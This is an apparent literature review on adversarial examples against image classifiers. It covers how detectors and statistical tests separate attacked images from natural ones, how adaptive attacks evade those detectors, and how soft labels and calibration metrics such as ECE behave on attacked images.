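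Gao and colleagues instead compared activations from the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained on natural images, and tuned the kernel on part of the data to maximise the test's power. With sets of 500 images and perturbations limited to 8/255, this test had the highest power of the tests they compared. It also worked when the activations came from a different network than the one attacked, such as a ResNet-34 when the attack targeted a ResNet-18.

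Attacked images differ from natural images in a network's activations, which is not very surprising because an attack works by changing those activations. These differences matter more for calibration than differences in raw pixels, because the network computes its probabilities from the activations.

Gao and colleagues also pointed out that attacked images may not be independent. This happens when an attacker makes several versions of one photograph, or attacks images on which the network was trained. An ordinary MMD test then gives too many false alarms, so they used a different resampling method. Calibration measurements have a similar problem, because four attacked versions of one photograph provide less evidence than four separate photographs.

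### Likelihood under a model of natural images

Another approach is to estimate the density of natural images directly. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, trained a PixelCNN on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. This is a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, so that the product of its predictions is a probability for the whole image:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

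They then attacked a ResNet in several ways, changing pixel values by up to 8 steps out of 255. The PixelCNN typically gave the attacked images probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than natural ones, although it was trained without information about the attacks or the ResNet. The difference was clearest for attacks that make larger changes. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for a small change, produced less unusual images, but these still differed noticeably from natural ones.

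Song and colleagues concluded that attacks fool classifiers mainly through covariate shift, because the classifier has seen too few training images in low-density regions. Their control experiment is evidence against this. Random noise of the same maximum size also made the images much less probable, but the ResNet's accuracy fell only from 92% to 87%. A one-step gradient attack reduced it to 15%, and an iterated attack similar to PGD reduced it to 0%. Low density therefore can't be the main reason for the errors. The important difference from random noise is that an attacker uses the network and the label to choose the direction of the change.

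Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, found a similar contrast in training. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on those fixed images with standard training. With changes of up to 16/255, the new network overfitted badly, and its test error rose again as training went on. This didn't happen with unmodified images or with Gaussian noise as large as 80/255, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the overfitting. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the labels, which were carried over from the original images and no longer suit the attacked ones.

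### Separate normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers. For each activation, such a layer subtracts the mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. During training it also keeps running averages of both to use later on new images. This works well if all images come from one distribution. If an activation averages 0 on natural images and 2 on attacked ones, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of about 1, which is wrong for both.

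Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, avoided this by giving the network a second set of normalisation layers that processes only attacked images. Attacked and unattacked images share all other weights. The network uses the second set only during training (*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, 2021). The attacked images served as extra training data to improve accuracy on unattacked images.

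For a large network, EfficientNet-B7, the method raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 percentage points. The gains were larger on three harder variants of the dataset:

- 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, which contains corruptions such as blur and noise
- 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong
- 4.8 points on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures of the images

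Xie and colleagues justified the second set of layers by saying that attacked and natural images have different underlying distributions. The accuracy gains fit this explanation but are indirect evidence for it, because they don't measure how far apart the distributions are. If the explanation is right, a network that trains on both kinds of image through the same layers has running averages that are a compromise between the two, which can distort its probabilities on either kind.

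### Non-robust features and the image manifold

Real images do seem to have features like $x_2$. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They took CIFAR-10 training images, attacked each one until a naturally trained network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, and labelled it as that class. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, who might see a picture of a dog labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on this dataset classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

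The new network could only have learned this from the small changes the attack made, so those changes must contain patterns that correlate with the class in natural photographs, even though people don't notice them. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the class well but a small change to the image can reverse them. An ordinary attack makes these features indicate another class while the label stays the same, as with $x_2$ in the example.

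This helps explain a naturally trained network's overconfidence. The network may have learned correctly that a pattern is strong evidence for "cat". Its confidence is then justified on natural images, where the pattern and the label go together, but not on attacked images, where the attacker added the pattern. But the experiment doesn't show that all adversarial examples work this way, or that the network weighs its evidence correctly on natural images.

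Other researchers describe the difference geometrically. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and this part is often called the image manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele compared ordinary adversarial examples with ones constrained to stay on the manifold. They used artificial images of letters, whose manifold they knew exactly, and real datasets, whose manifolds they approximated with learned models. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold. The network also misclassified some images found by searching along the manifold, but these errors behaved like ordinary test errors and became rarer as the network generalised better.

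Whether an adversarial image lies on the manifold of natural images affects how accurate we can expect a network's probabilities to be. An adversarial image on the manifold is a possible natural image that the network misclassifies, and natural training data constrain the network's output there. The data constrain the output very little off the manifold, which is where standard attacks that limit pixel changes mostly produce images. Nobody knows the exact manifold for photographs, so it is hard to say how far a given image is from it.

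### Detectors and attacks adapted to them

Attacked images differ enough from natural ones that many detectors are good at rejecting them when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who does know can search for a change that makes the classifier wrong and also keeps the detector's score low.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in this way, and all ten failed. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the ten came from Grosse and colleagues, who had added an extra output class for attacked images. On handwritten digits, this detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't take it into account. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the extended network directly, they succeeded every time with changes that were only 10% larger on average. They concluded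 that some properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic.

Later attacks also defeated PixelDefend. Song and colleagues used their density model as a defence, moving each image to a more probable one nearby before classifying it. This gave an otherwise undefended ResNet 46% accuracy under their strongest attack at size 8. They thought a direct attack on the whole system was impractical because the gradients vanished as they passed through the density model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got around this by substituting an approximate gradient, and reduced the accuracy to 9%. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) attacked PixelDefend with a search that needs no gradients. This took a lot of computation, which, according to the paper, can make a defence look safer than it is.

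Tests on whole sets of images have held up better. Gao and colleagues adapted PGD to evade their own test, but the test still detected the attack, and only 61% of the resulting images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) improved on this test with two new measurements. One compares how widely the network's activations are spread across a set of images, and the other compares how much the activations for each image vary when random noise is added to the image. The table gives the power of each test on CIFAR-10 against PGD with a limit of 4/255, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

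| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | ordinary | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Spread of activations | ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spread of activations | adapted | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Response to noise | ordinary | 0.49 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Response to noise | adapted | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Both combined | ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
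| Both combined | adapted | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The spread of the activations reveals ordinary PGD almost immediately, but an attacker who knows about the measurement can largely suppress this signal. The response to noise is a weaker signal but harder to suppress. These results are for sets that contain only attacked images. When 80% of a set of 50 images were natural, the power of the combined test against ordinary PGD fell to 0.35. Zhou and colleagues also note that harmless changes in the data can trigger the test.

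Detecting a single adversarial image is harder than detecting a set of them. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much the difference between a natural image and an altered version of it grew from each layer of a network to the next. They first used crops, flips and random noise to establish how much growth is normal. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the normal range at some layer, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest increase between layers accounted for 70% of the total growth.

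A detector can't compare an image with its original, so Yun and colleagues built one that looks for indirect signs of such jumps. On CIFAR-10 it separated AutoAttack images from natural ones almost perfectly. When attacks were adapted to the detector, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, the classifier and detector together withstood only 21% to 23% of them. With an adversarially trained classifier instead of the naturally trained one, they withstood over 93%.

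Fooling the classifier conflicts with evading the detector, which may be part of why evasion is difficult. For 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images, the direction that most increased the classifier's loss also tended to raise one of the detector's two scores.

The failures mean that an attacker can choose among many adversarial distributions, including some that a given detector can't tell apart from natural data, not that adversarial and natural images have the same distribution. This limits how much calibration can be improved by lowering a network's confidence whenever an image looks unusual. That correction could work well against standard PGD but leave the network overconfident against an attacker who accounts for it. It could also make the network underconfident on harmless but unfamiliar images. Yun and colleagues' detector raised too many false alarms when natural images changed substantially,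 until they reset its threshold using examples of the new images.

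## What the correct class probabilities of an adversarial image are

Measuring calibration requires a correct answer for every image. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this is the label in the dataset. An attacked image has no label of its own, and there are three possible substitutes:

- The inherited label, which assumes that a small change can't alter what the picture shows.
- Human judgement, meaning the share of people who choose each class when they see the altered image.
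- The natural posterior, $p(y|x')$, which is what an ideal classifier with unlimited natural data would compute for the altered image $x'$.

### One image, three answers

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) includes a photograph of a cat that already looks a little like a dog. Altering it to make networks classify it as a dog also made it look more like a dog to people, even when the change was 8/255.

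Suppose a network outputs 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" on 100 attacked pictures like this one. The last two "cat" values in the table are invented, but they illustrate how much the choice of reference can matter.

| Reference | Correct value for "cat" | Verdict on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited label | 1.00 | underconfident by 0.30 |
| Human judgement | 0.80 | underconfident by 0.10 |
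| Natural posterior | 0.55 | overconfident by 0.15 |

The natural posterior can be much lower than the human value because an ideal classifier also uses non-robust features. It could even favour "dog", as the natural posterior favoured the opposite label for a typical attacked input in the two-feature example. A naturally trained network that calls an attacked cat a dog may therefore be computing the right probability by this reference. Nobody can check this, because natural data contain almost no images like the attacked ones.

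The inherited label is easy to obtain, and standard robustness tests use it. It also fits the definition of the adversarial distribution, where the correct probability of "cat" is the share of attacked images at that point that started out as cats. But it can contradict the natural labels. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) gives an example with two possible inputs, 0 and $\varepsilon$, which belong to different classes with certainty. An attacker can turn either input into the other, and the inherited label is then wrong. If 30% of the data are at 0, the best classifier under adversarial training misclassifies 30% of the unattacked data, although a perfect classifier exists. Two photographs of different objects almost always differ by far more than 8/255 in some pixel, so this direct conflict should be rare on CIFAR-10.

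*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes a related distinction between two meanings of robustness. A robust classifier can be one that is correct at every point near an image, or one that is correct on the image itself and gives the same answer at every nearby point. Evaluating with inherited labels tests for the second kind. The first is harder to achieve when the labels are uncertain, because the correct class may change from point to point.

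### What people see in attacked images

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether attacks on networks also affect people. They used the inherited label as the correct answer, but acknowledged that a picture's true class is hard to define once it no longer shows a real scene. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attack targeted ten networks at once and changed pixel values by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit. As a control, the researchers flipped the same change upside down before adding it, and the flipped change hardly affected networks.

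Of the 35 people who classified cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the control. Some pictures showed neither of the two classes people could choose from, such as an aeroplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog. For these pictures, people chose the attacker's target class more than half the time. The changes therefore carry some information about the target class that people respond to, at least when they have very little time. Elsayed and colleagues argued that people with unlimited time still generally see the original class, and invited readers to check this by looking at the pictures.

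*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a larger study that all seven of these researchers also worked on, included a version without a time limit. People misclassified 13.5% of the cats and dogs attacked with a change of 32/255, compared with 8.9% of the controls, so their answers still agreed with the inherited label on about 86% of the attacked images. The attack may cause some of the extra errors by hiding useful details rather than by making a cat look like a dog.

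The study also tested changes of 2/255 to 16/255. Almost 400 people in each experiment looked at two altered versions of one picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Even at 2/255, they chose the version that the attack had pushed towards that class slightly more often than chance. In one experiment they chose it 52% of the time, while a network that the attacker had not used chose it 85.3% of the time. When people classified single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

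The 52% is not a class probability, because a picture of an omelette can look slightly more cat-like than another version of itself while everyone still calls it an omelette. These results suggest that human judgement is close to the inherited label at the usual limit of 8/255, but not always identical to it. They don't show how close the two are for CIFAR-10, because the pictures had at least 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and small pictures can be ambiguous even before an attack.

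The human judgments used as a reference also depend on which network is attacked. Veerabadran and colleagues compared attacks on a convolutional network, which processes an image through small local filters, with attacks on a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. People more often judged the images made by attacking the self-attention network to look like the target class.

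Researchers disagree about how well people can anticipate a network's mistakes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found reliable agreement between people and networks on a wide range of images, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and fell almost to chance after controlling for details such as the answer choices. It attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. This dispute matters less for calibration, because guessing which label a network would give to static is a different task from saying what an altered photograph shows.

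### How far an attack can shift the true probabilities

Dong and colleagues argue that inherited labels are partly wrong because an attack changes the correct probabilities, even if only slightly. They assume that every possible image $x$ has a true label distribution, $p(\cdot|x)$, which corresponds to the natural posterior. They measure this change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, the distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) is 0.2.

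They first consider an attack on the ideal classifier itself. The attacker takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the probability of the label $y$ fastest. The change is then at least

$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(p(\cdot|x),\,p(\cdot|x')\bigr) \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\bigl(1-p(y|x)\bigr)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the true probability can change from one image to another, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of $p(y|x)$ in any direction. The proof has four steps:

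1. The total variation distance is at least half the fall in the probability of $y$.
2. For a small step, this fall is about $\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient. The curvature can reduce it by at most $\varepsilon^2\sigma_M/2$.
3. At the nearest image that shows class $y$ with certainty, the probability is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero. The gradient at $x$ must therefore be at least $\sigma_m$ times the distance between the two images.
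4. Between them, the probability rises from $p(y|x)$ to 1 at a rate of at most $L$, so this distance is at least $(1-p(y|x))/L$.

The main term grows in proportion to the size of the attack and to the ambiguity of the image. It is four times as large for an image whose label has a true probability of 0.6 as for one whose label has a true probability of 0.9. If the label is completely certain, the bound guarantees no change.

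The bound is unlikely to give a useful number for photographs, because $\sigma_m$ is the smallest curvature across 3,072 dimensions. If the probability is flat in just one direction, such as brightening a corner of the background, $\sigma_m$ is zero and the bound is never positive. We also have to read the curvatures as magnitudes, since a probability can't curve upwards at its maximum. The result makes it plausible that attacks shift the true probabilities, but doesn't show by how much.

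### From shifted probabilities to label noise

Dong and colleagues define label noise as the share of training images whose assigned label differs from the true label, which is drawn at random from the true distribution. They prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, this share is at least the average distance between the assigned and true label distributions, minus a sampling error of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$. For $N = 50{,}000$ images and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling error is only 0.006. The attack shifts the true distribution, but inherited labels keep the distribution of the original images, so any shift creates label noise.

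To illustrate this, they imagine many copies of one picture that certainly shows a cat. Suppose an attack lowers the true probability of "cat" to 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 over the remaining classes. All copies keep the label "cat", but 10% of labels drawn from the new distribution would be another class. So 10% of the assigned labels count as wrong, even though each picture has changed only slightly. The example assumes the 10% shift, which doesn't follow from the bound because the bound guarantees nothing for a picture this clear.

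This noise makes a network overconfident, whereas random labelling mistakes make it underconfident. If annotators mislabel 10% of clear cat pictures at random, the best fit to the labels is 0.9 where the correct value is 1. The inherited labels in the example are less mixed than they should be, so they push a network towards 1 where the correct value is 0.9, without changing which class it predicts. A network that output 0.9 would be calibrated under the true distribution but underconfident by 0.1 when scored with inherited labels.

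The main evidence that this matters in practice is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training while robust accuracy on training images still rises. If label noise causes robust overfitting, larger attacks and more ambiguous images should make it worse, and both did in experiments on subsets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Dong and colleagues also trained a large network for over 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and its robust accuracy on test images eventually rose again. Ordinary training shows a similar second rise in test accuracy, but often only with a lot of label noise.

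The Gaussian noise control described earlier addresses the possibility that altered images are simply harder to learn. Dong and colleagues made the noise strong enough to raise the test error to about the level of the attacked images, and it did not cause overfitting. But this comparison is valid only if Gaussian noise leaves the true label distribution unchanged, which they did not test. Noise that strong may well make a small picture ambiguous. Attacks also differ from Gaussian noise in other ways, such as adding patterns that networks associate with particular classes, so the experiment doesn't establish that shifted labels cause the overfitting.

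### Whether a robust network approximates the true probabilities

Nobody has the ideal classifier, so Dong and colleagues ask whether an adversarially trained network can stand in for it. If it can, this would support what Goldblum and colleagues suspected about robust teachers. The argument is as follows:

1. Cover the $N$ training images with $M$ balls of radius $r$, which must be at least $\varepsilon$.
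2. If the true probabilities change slowly from image to image, they are similar throughout a ball. The share of each label in the ball is then a good estimate of them, provided that the ball contains many images.
3. If the network's outputs $q(x)$ also change slowly, the network can't fit every label in the ball separately. Its training loss is lowest when its outputs are close to the label shares.

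For $K$ classes and any chosen $\kappa \ge 1$, this gives a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ near at least a share $1-1/\kappa$ of the training images:

$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(q(x),\,p(\cdot|x)\bigr) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa M K}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} \;+\; \Bigl(\bigl(\tfrac{3}{2}-\tfrac{1}{K}\bigr)L_q + L\Bigr)\,r$$

The Lipschitz constants $L_q$ and $L$ limit how fast the network's outputs and the true probabilities can change. The number of balls needed, $M$, is the covering number.

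A total variation distance is never more than 1, so the bound is informative only if it is below 1. For example, CIFAR-10 has $K = 10$ and $N = 50{,}000$, and we might want a result that covers half the images ($\kappa = 2$) with $\delta = 0.05$. At a radius of 8/255, almost every ball contains a single photograph, so $M$ is close to $N$ and the square root is about 6.1. For the square root to fall to 0.1, 13 balls would have to cover all 50,000 images.

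Balls that large would contain pictures from different classes, which makes the other term too big. If a ball contains one picture that is certainly a cat and one that is certainly a ship, the probabilities at its centre must differ from those of at least one of the two pictures by at least 1 in total. Both pictures are within a distance $r$ of the centre, so $Lr$ is at least 1 and the bound is again useless. The bound can help only if each ball contains many pictures and never mixes clear examples of two classes. This is very unlikely for distances measured in pixels, since two photographs of cats can differ more than a cat and a ship against similar backgrounds.

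Dong and colleagues note that the bound becomes trivial if a group contains only one image. They answer that most images must share a group with many others, but this is true only if there are far fewer groups than images. The proof also assumes that the label of each attacked image is drawn from the true distribution at that image, which they deny in the rest of the paper. Adding an error term that grows with $\varepsilon$ could fix this.

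The lemma therefore suggests a possible mechanism but doesn't guarantee the result for photographs. A network whose outputs can't change much between similar images has to compromise between their labels, which can move its outputs towards the true probabilities. The paper warns that the approximation may be poor unless training regularises the network carefully.

### Fitting the labels to attacked images

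The practical method in the paper replaces inherited labels with softer ones:

1. Train a network $f$ adversarially in the usual way.
2. For each attacked training image $x'$, compute the target $\lambda f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}_y$, where $T$ is a temperature and $\mathbf{1}_y$ gives the inherited label a probability of 1.
3. Choose the values of $T$ and $\lambda$ that give the lowest cross-entropy on attacked images held out from training.
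4. Train a new network adversarially on these targets.

Temperature can't change which class $f$ ranks highest, so mixing in the label helps when $f$ is wrong. For example, if $f$ outputs 0.4 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog" on an adversarial image of a cat, a $\lambda$ of 0.8 gives targets of 0.52 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog".

The same temperature and $\lambda$ have to be used for all images. To check whether this is reasonable, Dong and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 images from two classes in known proportions and found the best values for individual blended images. The best temperatures were mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best $\lambda$ mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. This gives some support for using shared values, but blended images may not behave like adversarial ones.

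The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, at the best point in training and at the end.

| Training targets | Best | Last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited labels | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| Soft labels, $T = 2$, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| Soft labels, fitted $T = 1.47$, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |

The fitted labels almost eliminate robust overfitting, and the drop on CIFAR-100 also fell from 5.04 to 0.12 points. The best accuracy improves by only 1.7 points, so stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right time would give most of the same benefit. The drop can also be small without fitted values. With the fixed $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, averaging the network's weights over training and adding a naturally trained teacher reduced the drop on CIFAR-10 to 0.09 points.

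The fit itself relies on inherited labels. The held-out images are attacked versions of labelled photographs, and the cross-entropy compares the soft labels with the labels of those photographs. If an attack really turned 10% of cats into dogs, the held-out labels would still all say "cat", and the fit would count every "dog" as a mistake. It therefore can't detect the kind of label noise that motivates the method. (When fitting $\lambda$, Dong and colleagues replace $\mathbf{1}_y$ with the output of an overfitted network. Using the held-out label itself would make $\lambda = 0$ look perfect.)

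The fit estimates how well an attacked image predicts the class of its original, which is the posterior under the adversarial distribution for this particular attack. This is useful, and soft labels can improve training even if every inherited label is correct. A single label is a poor guide to an image's class probabilities, whether the image is attacked or natural. So the results are good evidence for softer targets, but not for the claim that attacks change the true class probabilities.

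### Other choices of target

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose changing the definition of robust error. With the network's output first in the divergence, as before, the usual definition and theirs are

$$R = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(x'),\,p(\cdot|x)\bigr), \qquad R_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(x'),\,p(\cdot|x')\bigr)$$

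The usual definition compares the network's output on the attacked image with the true probabilities of the original image, while the new one uses the true probabilities of the attacked image. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for the original image and 0.7 for the attacked image, with "dog" as the only alternative. A network that outputs exactly these probabilities has an error of 0.12 on the attacked image under the usual definition and zero under the new one.

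Nobody can compute the new error for photographs, since it requires $p(\cdot|x')$. Pang and colleagues instead prove a relation between the two. If a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality replaces the divergence, then

$$|R - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{new}} \;\le\; R + C$$

where $C$ is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the permitted distance. Reducing $R$ at first also reduces the upper limit on $R_{\text{new}}$. Once $R$ is below $C$, reducing it further raises the lower limit, which may help explain robust overfitting. In a one-dimensional example with known probabilities, $R_{\text{new}}$ did start to rise when $R$ reached $C$. The value of $C$ for real photographs is unknown.

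In practice, they keep the inherited label as the target and replace the divergence with squared error, $\lVert q(x') - \mathbf{1}_y \rVert^2$. The change raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 48.39% to 49.41%. For a larger network that also trained on a million generated images, the main gain was in natural accuracy, which rose from 85.97% to 88.61%, while robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 61.04%.

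Pang and colleagues also score their networks with inherited labels. They assume that the most probable class stays the same within the permitted distance, even if its probability changes. This assumption is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but measuring calibration also requires knowing how the probability changes. In the cat example, the network's output of 0.7 is exactly right, but scoring it with inherited labels would make it look underconfident by 0.3.

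Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the method of Stutz and colleagues, lowers the target confidence as the change $\delta$ gets larger:

$$\lambda(\delta)\,\mathbf{1}_y + \bigl(1-\lambda(\delta)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Bigl(1 - \min\bigl(1,\ \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty/\varepsilon\bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

With the method's setting of $\rho = 10$ and ten classes, the target for the original class is 1 on a natural image. It falls to 0.41 at a tenth of the permitted change and to 0.10 at half of it, which is hardly better than a random guess. These targets are meant to lower the classifier's confidence on attacked images so that those images are easy to reject. Despite the method's name, they don't estimate the correct probabilities under any of the three references, since people still recognise most pictures at half the permitted change.

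Stutz and colleagues set the rejection threshold so that 99% of correctly classified natural images pass, and compared the method with adversarial training that used equal numbers of natural and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the method was slightly worse against the kind of attack used in training, with an error of 68.4% on attacked images that passed the threshold, compared with 62.7% for adversarial training. It was much better against attacks that limit the total length of the change instead of the change per pixel, with an error of 52.2% versus 98.4%. Its error on natural images was also lower, at 6.7% versus 15.5%.

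Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, take soft labels from a running average of the network's own weights during training, so they need no separately trained network. If $\bar q(x)$ is the averaged network's output on the natural image at temperature $\tau$, the target is

$$\lambda_x\,\bar q(x) + (1-\lambda_x)\,\mathbf{1}_y, \qquad \lambda_x = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Bigl(\lambda - \bigl(\max_k \bar q_k(x) - \bar q_y(x)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

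The correction to $\lambda$ keeps the labelled class the most probable. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the averaged network gives "dog" 0.5 and the correct class "cat" 0.3, $\lambda_x$ falls to 0.6 and the targets become 0.30 for "dog" and 0.58 for "cat". On CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training and $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95, because the averaged network becomes more reliable. The best robust accuracy rose from 48.81% to 50.38%, and the drop from that best value by the end of training shrank from 5.62 to 3.20 points.

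At a given stage of training, Wu and colleagues give every attacked version of a picture the same target, while Dong and colleagues use soft labels that depend on the attacked version. The two methods conflict on whether an attack changes the correct probabilities, yet they improved the best robust accuracy by similar amounts, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Pang and colleagues gained 1.0 point without softening the labels at all. Higher robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method's targets are close to the correct class probabilities.

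## How the attack determines the measured calibration error

Even if everyone scores attacked images with their inherited labels, the measured calibration error depends on what the attacker optimises, when the attack stops, and which network the attacker uses to craft the images.

### When every prediction is wrong

If a network gets every attacked image wrong, the accuracy of every group of predictions is zero, and the formula for ECE reduces to

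$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m),$$

which is the mean confidence and can't be less than $1/K$ with $K$ classes, or 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Naturally trained networks such as the ResNet-18 of Goldblum and colleagues are therefore usually miscalibrated by arithmetic under PGD, whatever they have learned about class probabilities. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, ran into this problem with CIFAR-100 networks and concluded that ECE is not meaningful in such cases.

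A high temperature lowers the ECE on adversarial images but makes the outputs useless. Suppose a network always gives one wrong class a logit of 10 on these images and the other nine classes a logit of 0. Its confidence and ECE are both 0.9996. At a temperature of 100, both fall to 0.109. If the network has equally large logits on natural images and classifies 95% of them correctly, the same temperature puts its confidence on them 0.84 below its accuracy.

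In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) raised the temperature of a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Its mean confidence was then 50.00007% on unaltered reviews and 50.00004% on attacked ones. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 89%.

Temperature can also interfere with the attack. When Raina and colleagues lowered it until the classifier almost always put nearly all its probability on one class, accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20% to 59%, because the outputs gave the attack little information about which substitutions were helping. An attacker who readjusts the temperature removes almost all of this apparent gain. Anyone reporting calibration for a rescaled network therefore needs to state whether the attacker used the rescaled or the original outputs.

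### What ECE misses at low accuracy

Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $o$ the mean confidence in wrong predictions, and $u$ the mean amount by which confidence in correct predictions falls short of 1. Then

$$\bigl|(1-a)\,o - a\,u\bigr| \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; (1-a)\,o + a\,u$$

The expression on the left is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. If only 5% of predictions are correct, $a\,u$ is at most 0.05, so the network's confidence in its wrong predictions almost entirely determines the ECE.

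ECE can also be low when ranking predictions by confidence is useless. Suppose a network gets 30 of 100 attacked images right, with a confidence of 0.28 when it is right and 0.32 when it is wrong. If ECE uses 15 equal bins, all the predictions fall into the same bin. Their mean confidence is 0.308 and their accuracy is 0.30, so the ECE is only 0.008, even though the network is more confident when it is wrong. This can happen at any accuracy, so 50% is a rule of thumb. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that ECE can even reach zero without any change to the predictions, for instance if each one is given a confidence equal to the overall accuracy.

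Two other measures use the whole softmax output. The log loss is the cross-entropy on the correct class, and the Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the output and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Both are lowest on average when the outputs equal the posterior class probabilities. Here are three networks that always choose a wrong class out of ten:

| Typical output | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
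|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for a wrong class, 0.35 for the correct one | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 for a wrong class, 0.399 for another wrong one, 0.001 for the correct one | 0.60 | 6.91 | 1.52 |
| Almost exactly 0.1 for every class | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The third network has the best ECE, and the other two tie. The first network, whose second choice is always right, has the best log loss and Brier score. A student trained on the first network's outputs would learn something about the correct class, while a student trained on the third network's outputs would learn nothing about it.

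The log loss and the Brier score both mix calibration with the ability to tell classes apart, so a poor score could come from either. PGD maximises the log loss, which has no upper limit, so a few extreme images can dominate its average. The Brier score can't exceed 2. Some papers use a simpler version of the Brier score that compares only the confidence with whether the prediction was right. For a network that is always wrong, this version equals the average squared confidence, so like ECE it leaves out the probabilities of the other classes.

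### How different attacks change confidence

PGD usually continues after the predicted class has changed, because it can still raise the loss. Other attacks stop as soon as they succeed. *DeepFool* (2015) looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. It treats the boundaries between classes near the image as flat, moves the image to the closest one, and repeats this until the prediction changes. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attack then typically multiplies the total change by a factor such as 1.02 to make sure the image is past the boundary.

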